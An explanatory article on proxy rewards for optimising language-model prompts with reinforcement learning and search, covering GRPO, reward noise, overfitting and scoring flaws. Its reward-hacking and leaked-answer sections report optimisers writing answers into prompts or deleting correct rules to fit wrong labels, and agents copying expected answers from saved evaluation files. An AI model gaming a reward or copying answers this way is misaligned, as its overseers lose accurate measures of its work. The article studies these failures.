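# Proxy rewards for reinforcement-learning prompt optimisation

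## How reinforcement learning optimises a prompt

A prompt is the text given to a language model, made up of an instruction, sometimes a few worked examples, and the question itself. Small changes in wording can matter a great deal. In *PRewrite*, Kong, Amba Hombaiah and colleagues (2024) tested a model on GSM8K, a benchmark of grade-school maths problems. It got 29.9% of answers right with a bare starting prompt and 53.6% with a rewritten one. Prompt optimisation is the automatic search for better wording. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Automatic Prompt Engineering*, define it as finding the prompt with the highest expected score on some metric, over a dataset of questions and their answers. They count reinforcement learning as one of four families of method, alongside evolutionary search, gradient methods and asking a language model for better prompts.

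Reinforcement learning suits prompt optimisation because it needs neither gradients from the model being prompted nor access to its internals. Prompts consist of discrete tokens (words or pieces of words), so gradient methods cannot adjust them smoothly towards a better score. Trying every prompt is infeasible, since a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 3 × 10²³ prompts of only five tokens. Many of the best models are also available only through an interface that returns text and hides their internals. In reinforcement learning, one model, the prompt policy, learns by trial and error to write prompts. Another, the task model, answers using those prompts, and its weights stay fixed.

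The policy learns from a numerical reward for each prompt it tries. Training can rarely measure the designer's true objective, such as accurate and useful answers to future questions, so it maximises a proxy reward that stands in for that objective.

### One training step

*PRL* (Batorski, Kosmala and Swoboda, 2025) gives a clear example of the loop. It uses the same 7-billion-parameter language model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in both roles and trains only the copy that writes prompts, called the policy. For sentiment classification, the policy receives a plain instruction to label sentences from film reviews "positive" or "negative" and is asked to improve it. It writes out its reasoning and then a new prompt. Sampling with some randomness produces four different candidates per step.

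The task model then labels a sample of reviews with each candidate prompt. An answer earns one point if it is a valid label and another if it is correct, and the candidate's score is the average over the sample. The policy earns up to 1.5 more points for putting its reasoning and its prompt between the required markers.

Suppose the sample has ten reviews and the four candidates perform as follows. The figures are invented and leave out the marker points.

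| Candidate prompt | Valid labels | Correct labels | Reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: "Classify the review as positive or negative. Return only the label." | 10 | 8 | 1.8 | +0.88 |
| B: "Describe how the reviewer feels." | 2 | 2 | 0.4 | −1.36 |
| C: the text of A plus two sample reviews with labels | 10 | 9 | 1.9 | +1.04 |
| D: "Is this review good or bad?" | 5 | 4 | 0.9 | −0.56 |

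The advantage in the last column is the candidate's reward minus the group's mean (1.25), divided by the group's standard deviation (0.63). The training algorithm adjusts the policy's weights to make the tokens of A and C more probable and those of B and D less probable, roughly in proportion to the advantage. The four new prompts that the policy samples at the next step are therefore a little more likely to ask for the label alone.

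The changes add up over many steps. In the run that Batorski and colleagues show, the best prompt at iteration 100 was a bare instruction. By iteration 1,200 it contained two labelled film reviews that the policy had made up, although the reward had no term for including examples. Deleting the invented examples from the final prompts lowered scores by 1.4 percentage points on one sentiment dataset and by 11 on a task of telling subjective from objective sentences. Every 100 iterations, the researchers also sampled new prompts, tested them on held-out data and kept the best so far. The final output is a text prompt, so the policy can be discarded after training.

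In symbols, the policy $\pi_\theta$ with weights $\theta$ maximises

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D,\; p\sim\pi_\theta}\big[R(M(p,x),\,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$$

Here $x$ is a question from the dataset $D$, $y$ its stored answer, $p$ a prompt, $M(p,x)$ the task model's response and $R$ the proxy reward. The last term is a penalty, explained below. *Prompting Policies for Multi-step Reasoning and Tool-Use in Black-box LLMs* (Sayana, Todi and Jash, 2026) uses an objective of this form.

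### Comparing candidates within a group

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) is the rule that produced the advantages. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced it to train a model's own weights to solve maths problems, with 64 sampled answers per question. Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), the older standard, trains an additional network to predict how much reward to expect. GRPO uses the group's average reward instead, which saves memory. Both algorithms also cap how far a single update can shift the probabilities. *RLPROMPT* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2022) had already used the same arithmetic, standardising rewards across prompts for the same input because some inputs are easier than others and would otherwise dominate.

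The advantage depends only on differences in reward between candidates in the group. If all four candidates earn the points for correct markers, those points don't affect the advantage. If all four earn the same total, every advantage is zero and the reward contributes nothing to the policy update at that step.

Dividing by the standard deviation can turn a small difference in reward into a large advantage. If four candidates label 8, 8, 8 and 9 of the ten reviews correctly, with every label valid, the best candidate's advantage is +1.73. That is larger than any in the table, even though the candidate labelled only one more review correctly than the others. A small accidental difference can therefore change the policy as much as a real one, and so can a small systematic flaw in the reward.

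### The KL penalty

The term $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ is the Kullback–Leibler divergence. It compares each prompt's probability under the current policy with its probability under a reference policy, usually the policy's starting point, and averages the logarithm of that ratio over the prompts the policy now writes. A prompt that has become ten times as probable contributes ln 10, about 2.3. Batorski and colleagues set the weight $\beta$ to 0.04, so such a prompt subtracts roughly 0.09 from the objective above.

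The usual argument for the penalty is that an unconstrained policy will find outputs for which the reward is wrong. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives this reason for using the penalty when the reward is a trained model. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, add that the penalty protects fluency. Kong and colleagues credit it in part for the readability of their prompts.

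How much the penalty matters for prompt policies is unclear. Sayana and colleagues found that performance was not sensitive to its weight, and they attribute their readable prompts to the language model they started from. *RLPE* (Singhal, Maamari and Tambwekar, 2026) set the weight to zero and still trained a competitive prompt writer. In *Target Policy Optimization* (2026), by contrast, GRPO collapsed under sparse reward once the penalty was removed. But those models were trained from scratch, and the penalty held them near the policy that had generated the latest samples, not near a capable starting point, so the result is evidence about the stability of updates more than about the quality of prompts.

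### What the prompt policy looks like

The earliest of these designs builds prompts one token at a time. Deng and colleagues took a small frozen language model, inserted one trainable layer, and used it to pick prompts of two or five tokens for a classifier. After training, they discarded the layer and kept the tokens. The prompts worked well and carried over to other models, but they were often gibberish, because a reward computed from the task model's output does not favour prompts that people can read.

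Kong and colleagues used PPO to train a full language model as the policy, which rewrites an existing instruction. Given "Answer the question", it produced a paragraph asking for a short, direct answer of no more than 15 words and supplied an example. Such a policy starts out writing ordinary prose, so training explores variations on sensible instructions instead of arbitrary strings.

Since 2025 most of the variety has been in what the policy gets to see:

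- Batorski and colleagues show it a base prompt and train a separate policy for each dataset.
- Batorski and Swoboda (2025), in *GPS*, show it the individual question as well, and it writes a new prompt for every question.
- Sayana and colleagues show it earlier prompts with their scores and written critiques of the failures.
- Singhal and colleagues show it ten attempts by the task model, each marked right or wrong, and it writes one prompt for the whole task. Their policy has 9 billion parameters and trains on eight candidates per group.

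The loop can also optimise prompts for image generators. In *GDB-Reward* (2026), the policy writes prompts for a frozen generator, and the reward is a score for graphic design.

### Search methods use the same rewards

Plain search is a strong competitor to reinforcement learning. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searches over a pool of prompts and changes no weights, so it is not reinforcement learning. Each round, it picks a prompt, runs it on a small batch of questions, and gives a language model the transcript, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error messages. The language model diagnoses what went wrong and revises the prompt. If the revision scores higher on the batch, it joins the pool.

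Agrawal and colleagues report that GEPA beat GRPO by 6% on average over six tasks, with up to 35 times fewer trial runs. But their GRPO baseline trained the weights of the answering model, so the result does not show whether search beats a trained prompt policy. More direct comparisons are mixed. Sayana and colleagues' method beat GEPA on two logic tasks, 91% to 79% and 90% to 68%, with fewer than 50 test questions in each. Singhal and colleagues' policy beat GEPA on two benchmarks but trailed it on a planning benchmark (0.47 against 0.51). It trailed by more on a logic benchmark that it was not trained on (at best 0.54 against 0.66).

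Whether prompts are optimised by reinforcement learning or by a search method such as GEPA makes little difference to the choice of reward. GEPA's written feedback provides more information than a number alone, but GEPA still uses a numerical metric to select which prompts to keep. If that metric favours the wrong prompts, search will find them, as reinforcement learning would.

### Sparse and dense rewards

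A sparse reward has few distinct values, often only pass or fail at the end. A dense reward is graded, so it can separate outputs that would get the same pass-or-fail score. Clay and colleagues compared the two on a single competition maths problem, training a model's weights rather than a prompt policy. The model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training. Training with a pass-or-fail reward raised this to 10.2%, while training with partial credit for five intermediate steps raised it to 92.2%. This is an idealised case, because they built the partial credit around the known solution to that problem. The same mechanism applies to prompts, since a policy learns nothing from pass-or-fail scoring when every candidate in a group fails. Scoring each prompt on several questions reduces the problem, because ten pass-or-fail results allow eleven different averages.

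A dense reward can hurt performance. Clay and colleagues also trained models to reproduce a film quotation, rewarding them for getting close to it letter by letter. This helped a model that had almost never produced the line. But a model that already knew the line ended with fewer exact matches than under pass-or-fail scoring, probably because near misses received almost as much reward as exact matches.

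### Reward hacking and the three families of reward

Reward hacking is behaviour that raises the proxy reward while lowering the true objective. Batorski and Swoboda found a form of it specific to prompts. Their policy receives the question, and the reward depends on whether the task model answers correctly, so the policy can solve the question itself and write the answer into the prompt. This raises accuracy during training without teaching the policy to write helpful prompts. When they switched to larger task models, accuracy improved less with prompts that contained leaked answers than with prompts that did not.

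One remedy for leaked answers is to have another language model check each prompt and deduct a point if it contains the answer, which on maths and logic questions cancels the point for correctness. Another is to sometimes score a prompt on different questions from the same task, where a leaked answer is useless. Both suppressed the leaks but made the prompts fit the individual question less well. The training already included a KL penalty with weight 0.04, but a prompt can state the answer in good English without straying far from how the policy wrote at the start, so the penalty is a weak defence against leaks.

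The three main kinds of reward differ in what a policy can exploit. Task-success metrics compare the task model's output with the answer marked correct in the dataset (the reference answer), or apply a test such as running the code. Confidence rewards use the probabilities that the task model assigns to text. Learned scorers are models that grade the output, often trained on human judgements of which response is better.

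### Log-probability, perplexity and entropy

Confidence rewards rest on three quantities, all computed from the probabilities a language model gives to possible next tokens.

Log-probability is the logarithm of the probability that a model assigns to a text. If the task model gives the label "positive" a probability of 0.8, the log-probability is ln 0.8, or −0.22. The closer the value is to zero, the more probable the text. A text's log-probability is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so longer texts tend to have lower values.

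Perplexity is the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token. Averaging corrects for length, and a lower perplexity means the text is more predictable. For example, if a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.5, 0.25, 0.5 and 0.25, the average negative log-probability is 1.04 and the perplexity is 2.8, equivalent to a choice among 2.8 equally likely tokens at each step.

Entropy describes a whole distribution instead of one text. It is the average negative log-probability over all possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. A model that assigns probability 0.8 to "positive" and 0.2 to "negative" has an entropy of 0.50. An even split gives 0.69, the maximum for two options, and a split of 0.99 to 0.01 gives 0.06.

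The entropy is 0.06 whether the favoured label is right or wrong. When Clay and colleagues trained a model's weights with random rewards on 100 maths prompts, entropy fell slightly, but accuracy on GSM8K dropped from 86% to about 32%.

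## Task-success rewards and how much signal they carry

Task-success rewards separate right answers from wrong ones, which confidence alone cannot do. But a single pass or fail carries little information, so it takes many responses to tell which of two similar prompts is better. A prompt can also raise a correctly computed score for reasons that do not carry over to new questions or real use.

### How the checks work

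Exact match scores a response 1 if its answer is identical to the reference answer, usually ignoring capitals and punctuation, and 0 otherwise. "Paris, France" scores 0 if the reference is "Paris". A wrong answer and a missing answer both score 0, so guessing carries no penalty. Accuracy is the average of these scores over a sample of questions. F1 is a softer alternative that gives partial credit for words shared with the reference. Kong and colleagues tried both.

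Batorski and colleagues add a point to their classification reward for a valid label, which makes the reward denser but also changes how prompts rank. On ten reviews, a prompt that produces ten valid but wrong labels averages 1.0, the same as a prompt that produces five correct labels and five unusable answers.

Summaries and simplified sentences have no single correct form, so the rewards for those tasks are overlap scores. ROUGE measures how many words and word sequences a summary shares with a reference summary. SARI scores which words a rewritten sentence keeps, adds and deletes. Both give partial credit, but a good summary scores badly on ROUGE if its wording differs from the reference.

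Unit tests suit code, because running a program on known inputs shows directly whether it works. Mohammadi Esfahani, Kahani and Ajila (2026), in *Prompt Optimization for LLM Code Generation via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a policy that edits a programming prompt over several steps while the code-writing model stays frozen. At each step the policy leaves the prompt alone, mutates some of its words, or has a language model rewrite it. The task model then writes a program, and the reward depends on the fraction $\rho$ of tests that the program passes:

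$$R = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if all tests pass} \\ \rho & \text{if some tests pass} \\ -1 & \text{if no test passes} \\ -2 & \text{if the program does not run} \end{cases}$$

On MBPP+, a benchmark of short Python tasks, the trained policy solved 57.6% of tasks with the weakest of three code models, while choosing among the same three edits at random solved 31.1%. With the strongest model, the figures were 85.5% and 79.1%. These scores count a task as solved if the program passes every test at any step, so they cover several attempts. Mohammadi Esfahani and colleagues also tried a pass-or-fail reward and found that training was slower and less stable, but they give no separate scores for it.

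Because their formula gives partial credit, a policy can earn more total reward by nearly solving a task than by solving it. An episode ends when a program passes every test, and the policy's total is the sum of its rewards over the steps. A policy that solves the task immediately earns 1, while one that stays at 90% of the tests for ten steps earns 9, unless training heavily discounts later rewards. Full success rates rose, so the policy cannot have relied heavily on this.

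A program can check constraints such as a word count or a forbidden keyword without a reference answer. IFBench is a benchmark of instructions with constraints like these. In *p1*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) trained a prompt policy on tasks of this kind. The reward was 1 if the response met every constraint and 0 otherwise, so a response that met four out of five constraints received 0.

### Why pass-or-fail scores teach slowly

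If a group has 16 candidate prompts, and each gets one try at a question that the task model answers correctly 2% of the time, the chance that all 16 fail is 0.98¹⁶, or about 72%. The policy learns nothing from those groups. Very easy questions have the same problem, since at a 98% success rate all 16 candidates succeed in about 72% of groups. At a 50% success rate, the chance that all 16 get the same result is about 1 in 33,000.

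In another 24% of groups on the hard question, exactly one candidate succeeds. GRPO then gives that candidate an advantage of +3.87 and the other fifteen −0.26 each. If the 16 prompts were equally good, the success was luck, but the update still makes that one prompt's wording more probable.

Trying each prompt on ten such questions cuts the share of groups with no success to 4%, but takes 160 responses per group instead of 16. One success in ten is still weak evidence that a prompt is better than the others in its group.

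### Real differences and noise

Gao and Wang's paper gives a formula for how much of the spread in measured scores is real. Take $N$ prompts, $K$ questions and $M$ responses to each question. Let $p_{n,k}$ be the chance that the task model answers question $k$ correctly under prompt $n$, and let $p_n$ be that prompt's average over the questions. The expected variance of the measured scores is $V_{\text{noise}} + V_{\text{real}}$, where

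$$V_{\text{noise}} = \frac{N-1}{N}\cdot\frac{\overline{p_{n,k}(1-p_{n,k})}}{KM}, \qquad V_{\text{real}} = \overline{(p_n-\bar p)^2}$$

and a bar means an average. The first term exists because the task model samples its responses with some randomness, so the same prompt can pass on one try and fail on the next. More responses shrink it. The second term is what the policy needs to learn from, and repeating the same questions does not change it.

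For example, suppose the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 percentage points around 50%, and there are 30 questions, each with a success rate near 50%. The true variance is 0.02², or 0.0004. With one response per question, the noise variance is about 0.25/30, or 0.0083, which corresponds to a standard deviation of about 9 percentage points. The noise variance falls to the level of the true variance at about 20 responses per question. That is 600 responses per prompt, or 9,600 for a group of 16 prompts, and noise still accounts for about half of the variance in measured accuracy.

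Fewer responses are enough if the questions differ widely in difficulty, because a question that the task model nearly always gets right or wrong adds little noise. If half the questions have a 10% success rate and the other half have a 90% rate, seven or eight responses are enough.

### Instruction following and competition maths

Gao and colleagues ran the same reinforcement-learning procedure on IFBench, which tests instruction following, and on AIME, a competition for strong high-school mathematicians. They used Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, a 4-billion-parameter model, as both the prompt policy and the frozen task model, with 16 candidate prompts per step and one or two responses per question. On IFBench, training on 64 questions raised test accuracy from 35.0% to 39.5%. On AIME, they trained on the 30 questions from 2024 and tested on those from 2025. The training reward stayed flat, and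 test accuracy rose only from 47.0% to 47.2%. The search method GEPA reached 39.1% on IFBench and also did not improve on AIME.

To find out why, they took 16 prompts from the untrained policy and sampled 128 responses to every question with each prompt. The real differences between prompts were larger than the noise on the instruction-following questions but smaller on AIME. This is probably because a prompt can get a model to check every constraint but can't do much to make up for missing mathematical ability.

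They also trained on ten AIME questions one at a time, with 32 responses per prompt. The reward rose most on the questions where the prompts differed most. So the policy could learn from some of the questions individually, even though it had learned nothing from training on all 30 together.

### Why more questions can weaken the signal

Averaging the reward over more questions reduces noise, but it can also reduce the real differences between prompts. Suppose prompt A solves one question 70% of the time and another 30% of the time, and prompt B does the reverse. The prompts differ by 40 percentage points on each question, but both average 50% across the two.

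Gao and colleagues computed the real differences between prompts and the noise for question subsets of different sizes. On both IFBench and AIME, the real differences shrank as the subsets grew. With the number of responses per question held fixed, the ratio of real differences to noise stayed level on IFBench and fell on AIME. They take the level ratio on IFBench as a sign that a prompt that helps with one question there tends to help with the others.

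The formula supports the weaker conclusion that when the ratio falls, as on AIME, prompts that help on some questions tend to hurt on others. If a prompt's effects on different questions were unrelated, both terms would shrink in proportion to $1/K$ and the ratio would stay level. If a prompt helped consistently across questions, the ratio would rise.

To remedy this, they train on fewer questions. They estimate the real variance for every possible pair by subtracting the estimated noise, then keep the pairs with large real variance. Each question gets 16 responses instead of one, so scoring a prompt takes about the same total compute. The table gives test accuracy, in percent, on AIME and on HMMT, a university-run maths tournament.

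| Training questions | AIME 2025 | AIME 2026 | HMMT Nov 2025 | HMMT Feb 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 47.0 | 54.4 | 40.7 | 27.9 |
| All 30 | 47.2 | 54.6 | 40.3 | 27.0 |
| Best pair | 54.0 | 62.2 | 45.4 | 29.4 |
| Another selected pair | 50.1 | 57.2 | 42.3 | 28.3 |
| Better single question | 47.8 | 55.2 | 41.3 | 28.0 |
| Worse single question | 45.0 | 51.3 | 38.6 | 26.1 |

The prompt trained on the best pair of questions instructs the model to write down its raw thoughts, including dead ends, doubts and backtracking. This advice is general, which may be why two questions were enough. The prompt also raised the scores of a 30-billion-parameter model from the same family.

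The gain on AIME 2025 is about two questions out of 30, so the improvement on the other contests is important evidence that it was not luck. But the method depends heavily on the choice of questions and on the model. With the smaller Qwen3-1.7B model, the best pair raised AIME 2025 accuracy only from 35.6% to 37.0%, and the February HMMT score fell slightly.

On IFBench, training on fewer questions produced worse prompts. Test accuracy was 39.5% after training on all 64 questions, 37.4% with 16, 35.7% with four and 35.4% with one. Training reward, however, rose by 0.15 with all 64 questions and by 0.38 with one. The reward is easier to increase on a few questions, but the prompt may then fit only those questions. Gao and colleagues leave open how to predict when prompts trained on a small subset will generalise.

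### The winner's score is too high

Most methods end by choosing one prompt from many, usually by its score on a validation set. In Batorski and colleagues' experiments, this step raised average accuracy on seven classification datasets from 79.5% to 82.1%. But the highest score is usually partly due to luck, so it overstates how well the prompt will do on new questions.

If ten prompts all have a true accuracy of 70% and each is tested on 100 examples, each measured score has a standard deviation of 4.6 points. The highest of ten independent draws from a normal distribution is on average 1.54 standard deviations above the mean, so the highest measured score will be about 77% on average. With 25 examples per prompt, it will be about 84%.

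In practice, the candidates answer the same examples and many are rewrites of one another, so their errors are correlated. Errors that all the candidates share do not affect which one wins, so a correlation of 0.5 reduces the winner's excess on 100 examples from 7 points to 5.

Hu and Tang (2026), in *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, measured how much selection inflates an instruction's score in prompt search. A language model rewrote its own instruction, four versions at a time, and the loop kept the best version if it beat the current one on a set of selection questions. Hu and Tang also scored the instructions on 600 held-out questions. With 16 selection questions, the final instruction scored 13 to 20 points higher on those than on the held-out questions. With 256, the gap was 1 to 5 points.

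GEPA's validation scores were similarly inflated. Hu and Tang ran it with 16 validation questions on a question-classification task (TREC), a set of banking queries (Banking77) and GSM8K:

| Task | Gain on validation questions | Gain on held-out questions |
|---|---|---|
| TREC | +38.8 points | +19.2 points |
| Banking77 | +18.8 | +1.2 |
| GSM8K | +6.2 | −0.9 |

A larger validation set made the reported gains more accurate but did not reliably produce better prompts. With 256 questions, GEPA's reported and held-out gains differed by at most 3 points, yet its held-out gains were no larger. Scoring each prompt on more questions used up the budget, and GEPA found only three candidates. Even with more than twice the budget, the larger set gave no advantage. MIPROv2, which searches a fixed pool of proposed instructions, did benefit from the larger set. Its held-out gain on TREC was 11.4 points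 with 256 validation questions and 5.8 with 16.

Hu and Tang also tested stricter rules for accepting a new prompt, and none reliably beat keeping whichever prompt scored higher. A fresh test set is a better remedy for the reporting problem. Scoring the first and last prompts on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, although individual estimates were still off by about 6 points.

These experiments used search, but the same bias applies when reinforcement learning ends by choosing the prompt with the best validation score. It affects the training reward less if each step draws new questions, because a prompt that scores well by chance on one sample has no such advantage on the next.

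### Other measurements of overfitting

Mitra and Mahmud (2026), in *Beyond Aggregate Accuracy*, found a smaller gap in 17 runs of a search method that tries at most three revisions, with average gains of 7.9 points on validation questions and 5.2 on test questions. On a legal task, deciding whether a statement is hearsay, one revised prompt raised validation accuracy from 76% to 96%. On the test set, it corrected seven answers but made six others wrong, for a net gain of one in 49. Some changes in individual answers are noise. With an unchanged prompt, four of 30 AIME problems were solved in one evaluation and three in the next.

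On a small selection set, prompts that differ widely in performance can score the same, and a harmful edit can raise the score. In *More Debate, Same Evidence* (2026), two prompts both scored 16 out of 24 on the development examples but differed by 8.3 points on 120 held-out examples. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) describes an edit that raised F1 by 0.8 points on the selection set and lowered it by 6.2 points on the test set.

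Selecting a prompt on a small sample can still be better than not selecting one. In *How Should a Prompt Optimizer Spend a Tight Budget?* (2026), the median rank correlation between prompts' scores on a small validation sample and on held-out questions was only 0.20, but the selected prompt beat the average candidate by a median of 1.7 points. In *Reflective Prompt Optimization of a Deep-Research Agent* (2026), a prompt chosen on 24 tasks raised the average score on 500 tasks about other topics from 0.702 to 0.781, a smaller gain than on the validation tasks.

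Besides lucky selection, overfitting can occur when a prompt fills up with advice that fits only the training questions. *TextReg* (2026) calls this prompt distributional overfitting, where performance on the training questions improves but the gap between it and performance on a different set of questions widens. The prompts often become longer and collect narrow instructions. For example, Gao and colleagues found that a prompt GEPA wrote for AIME contained formulas for geometry problems about line segments of fixed length between two axes. The prompt scored 46.9% on AIME 2025, no better than the unoptimised model.

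### Prompts fitted to the answer format

A program must find the answer in a response before scoring it, so a prompt can raise the reward by making answers easier to find. *When Correct Isn't Usable* (2026) counts an answer only if it is correct and in the required format. Accuracy by this measure rose from 0% to 34.3% with prompts that enforced the format. The improvement is useful, but the initial 0% reflected unusable output as well as any lack of knowledge.

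A lenient scoring program has the opposite weakness, because it can reward responses that break the required format. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (Han and Kim, 2026) tested GEPA, MIPROv2 and TextGrad, which revises prompts using written criticism. The task was HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs. The starting prompt told the model to return only a single JSON object, a structured format for software. The optimisers received only the exact-match score, and the scoring program accepted the first JSON object it found anywhere in the response.

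| | Starting prompt | GEPA | MIPROv2 | TextGrad |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact match, 200-token limit | 19.3% | 53.6% | 40.6% | 51.7% |
| No JSON found, 200-token limit | 0.7% | 27.5% | 47.0% | 13.9% |
| Exact match, 1,024-token limit | 19.3% | 62.2% | 63.9% | 54.9% |
| Reasoning before the JSON, 1,024-token limit | 2.7% | 38.9% | 62.2% | 25.7% |

The optimised prompts made the model reason before answering. Accuracy rose, but the 200-token limit used in training cut off many responses before the answer. A longer limit removed those failures and raised accuracy further. Although the optimised prompts nearly always kept the wording of the original requirements, the model still wrote text before the JSON, which a strict parser would reject.

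Whether these prompts are worse depends on the software that reads the output. They are a clear improvement for a tolerant program with a generous limit, but many of the extra correct answers are useless to a strict one.

Han and Kim then gave a score of zero to any output that broke a stated requirement. With GEPA, the share of strictly valid outputs rose from 19% to 74%, while exact match fell from 53.6% to 47.4%. MIPROv2 returned the starting prompt in every run. That prompt scored only about 5% under the new reward because about 90% of its outputs broke the JSON rule, mostly by putting formatting marks around the object. The stricter reward was closer to the true objective but sparser.

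### Wrong answers and faulty scoring code

Reference answers and scoring programs contain mistakes, and an optimiser can make a prompt worse by fitting them. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (Wahi, 2026) describes several cases from prompt-search systems used for contract and code review. In one, a data-processing bug labelled a contract compliant although it lacked required tax clauses. The agent correctly reported the omission and lost credit for it. The optimiser then deleted the tax rules from the prompt, which improved agreement with the wrong label.

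In another case, the task was to rate code from 1 to 5. The optimiser replaced the whole scoring guide with a placeholder, and the model's output no longer contained any ratings. The scoring program silently filled in a 3 for each missing rating. Since 3 was closer to the human average than the model's original ratings were, the average error fell from 0.96 to 0.92, so the system selected the broken prompt.

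A third program accepted a quotation from a contract only if at least half of the distinct words across the quotation and the reference appeared in both. It rejected correct quotations that left out standard wording. A prompt policy trained on that score would learn to quote more text than a reader needs.

Wahi's field report covers small test suites, mostly with single runs, so it doesn't reliably show how common such failures are. It does show that they occur without any intent to cheat, because the optimiser only has to keep whatever scores higher.

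### Leaked answers

Answers can leak into the prompt, as they did when Batorski and Swoboda's policy solved questions and wrote the results into it. The risk is greater when the prompt writer sees the reference answer. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (Richter, Ghamizi and Papadakis, 2026) deliberately allows this. Its guidelines are meant to help users specify what they need, so a language model simulates the user and takes the missing details from the reference answer.

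To stop the prompt-writing model from copying the answer, one method compares short character sequences in the prompt and the reference answer, ignoring any that were already in the question. If the prompt reproduces too large a share of the remaining sequences, the method rejects it and the model tries again. If every attempt fails, the task model gets the original question.

The check misses paraphrases and short results at the end of long solutions. If the reference is a page of working that ends in 42, a prompt containing "42" copies almost none of it, so the check passes it. Richter and colleagues therefore also reject phrases such as "The final answer is" and instruct the prompt writer not to reveal answers, though an instruction is weaker protection than a filter.

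Leaks can also occur when the test data isn't kept separate from the data used for optimisation. Mitra and Mahmud ran their optimiser on the hearsay task with the 64 test questions withheld, and accuracy rose from 68.8% to 73.4%. When they gave it the same questions as feedback, accuracy on them reached 95.3%, a gain more than five times as large, though this was a single comparison.

Agents with access to files can find answers without help from the prompt. In Wahi's systems, agents found saved results from earlier evaluations and copied the expected answers. They passed all 47 cases in a contract suite, compared with 68.1% after Wahi removed the files and the agents' access to tools. The perfect score revealed the copying, because one case had a faulty reference answer that no honest analysis would produce. A prompt optimiser can learn to encourage this behaviour. Wahi's automatic checks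 rejected three proposed prompt changes that told the agent to read files or run commands.

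## Rewarding the probability of a known right answer

Pass-or-fail scoring doesn't measure how close the task model came to the right answer. Suppose a sentiment classifier gives the right label a probability of 0.45 under one prompt and 0.05 under another. Both prompts fail if the model outputs a more probable wrong label. A reward based on the probability of the reference answer is higher for the first prompt, so a policy can learn even from a group in which every prompt fails. Unlike rewards for the model's confidence in its own answer, this reward requires a dataset of right answers.

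### How to compute it

For a prompt $p$ and $K$ questions $x_k$ with reference answers $y_k$, the two basic versions are

$$R_{\text{prob}}(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} P_M(y_k\mid p,x_k), \qquad R_{\text{log}}(p)=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K}\log P_M(y_k\mid p,x_k)$$

where $P_M$ is the probability that the task model assigns to a text. The task model does not have to write anything. The scoring program places the reference answer after the prompt and question, runs the model over the text once, and reads off the probability of each answer token given the tokens before it. The product of these is the probability of the answer. This costs less than generating a response, but it is impossible with an interface that returns only text.

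When an answer has several tokens, the reward depends on how their probabilities are combined. *RLPR* (Yu, Ji and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a three-token answer whose token probabilities are 0.01, 0.7 and 0.9 in one case and 0.05, 0.7 and 0.9 in another.

| Way of combining | First token at 0.01 | First token at 0.05 |
|---|---|---|
| Probability (product) | 0.006 | 0.032 |
| Log-probability | −5.07 | −3.46 |
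| Perplexity | 5.4 | 3.2 |
| Mean token probability | 0.54 | 0.55 |

The product rises fivefold, while the mean hardly changes.

### Comparisons with accuracy

In *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) made an early comparison of this reward with accuracy. Their search method, APE, has a language model propose instructions and keeps the one with the highest score. They considered scoring by execution accuracy, which on most tasks is exact match, and by the log-probability of the right answer, which they hypothesised would distinguish poor instructions more finely. They generated 250 instructions for each of 24 language tasks, such as turning nouns into plurals, and measured how well each score's ranking agreed with test accuracy. Execution accuracy agreed better, and they made it the default.

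*GFlowPO* (Cho, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar result for a policy trained to sample prompts in proportion to their reward. The natural choice of reward in its framework was the likelihood of the training answers, but on most of the paper's tasks this correlated only weakly with test accuracy. The paper replaced it with the number of correct answers.

One reason for the mismatch is that when a model outputs its most probable answer, it is correct whenever the right answer ranks first, whatever the exact probability. For example, on ten questions with two possible labels, one prompt might give the right label a probability of 0.45 every time, so the model gets all ten wrong. Another might give it 0.6 on six questions and 0.1 on four, so the model gets six right. The first prompt still has the higher mean probability (0.45 against 0.40) and the higher mean log-probability (−0.80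 against −1.23).

Mean probability equals accuracy if the model instead samples its answers according to their probabilities. The first prompt would then be right 45% of the time and the second 40%. Whether mean probability matches accuracy therefore depends on how the task model chooses its answers in use. Log-probability does not equal accuracy in either case, and it gives a lot of weight to questions where the right answer is very unlikely. Raising the right answer's probability from 0.0001 to 0.001 adds 2.3 to the log-probability. Raising it from 0.4 to 0.9 adds only 0.8, although only this second change would correct a two-label classifier's answer.

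Prompts that ask for reasoning cause a further problem. If the scoring program puts the reference answer straight after the question, an instruction to think step by step can lower the reward by making an immediate answer less likely. Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues avoided this by scoring the likelihood of whole solutions. They collected reasoning that a model had written after the phrase "Let's think step by step", discarded solutions with wrong answers, and searched for the opening that made the remaining solutions most likely. The best one they found began "Let's work this out in a step by step way". It raised accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K and from 78.7% to 82.0% on MultiArith, another set of arithmetic problems.

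### Perplexity as a reward for a prompt policy

Kong and colleagues trained their prompt policy with four different rewards, using PaLM 2-S as the task model. The perplexity reward used the perplexity of the correct labels, where lower is better. The datasets were AG News (sorting news articles by topic), SST-2 (the sentiment of film reviews) and Natural Questions (short factual questions). The table gives test accuracy, or exact match for Natural Questions, in percent.

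| Reward | AG News | Natural Questions | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No optimisation | 76.9 | 24.1 | 96.3 |
| Accuracy or exact match | 84.5 | 29.3 | 96.5 |
| F1 | 84.5 | 30.6 | 96.6 |
| Perplexity | 60.1 | 12.7 | 95.8 |
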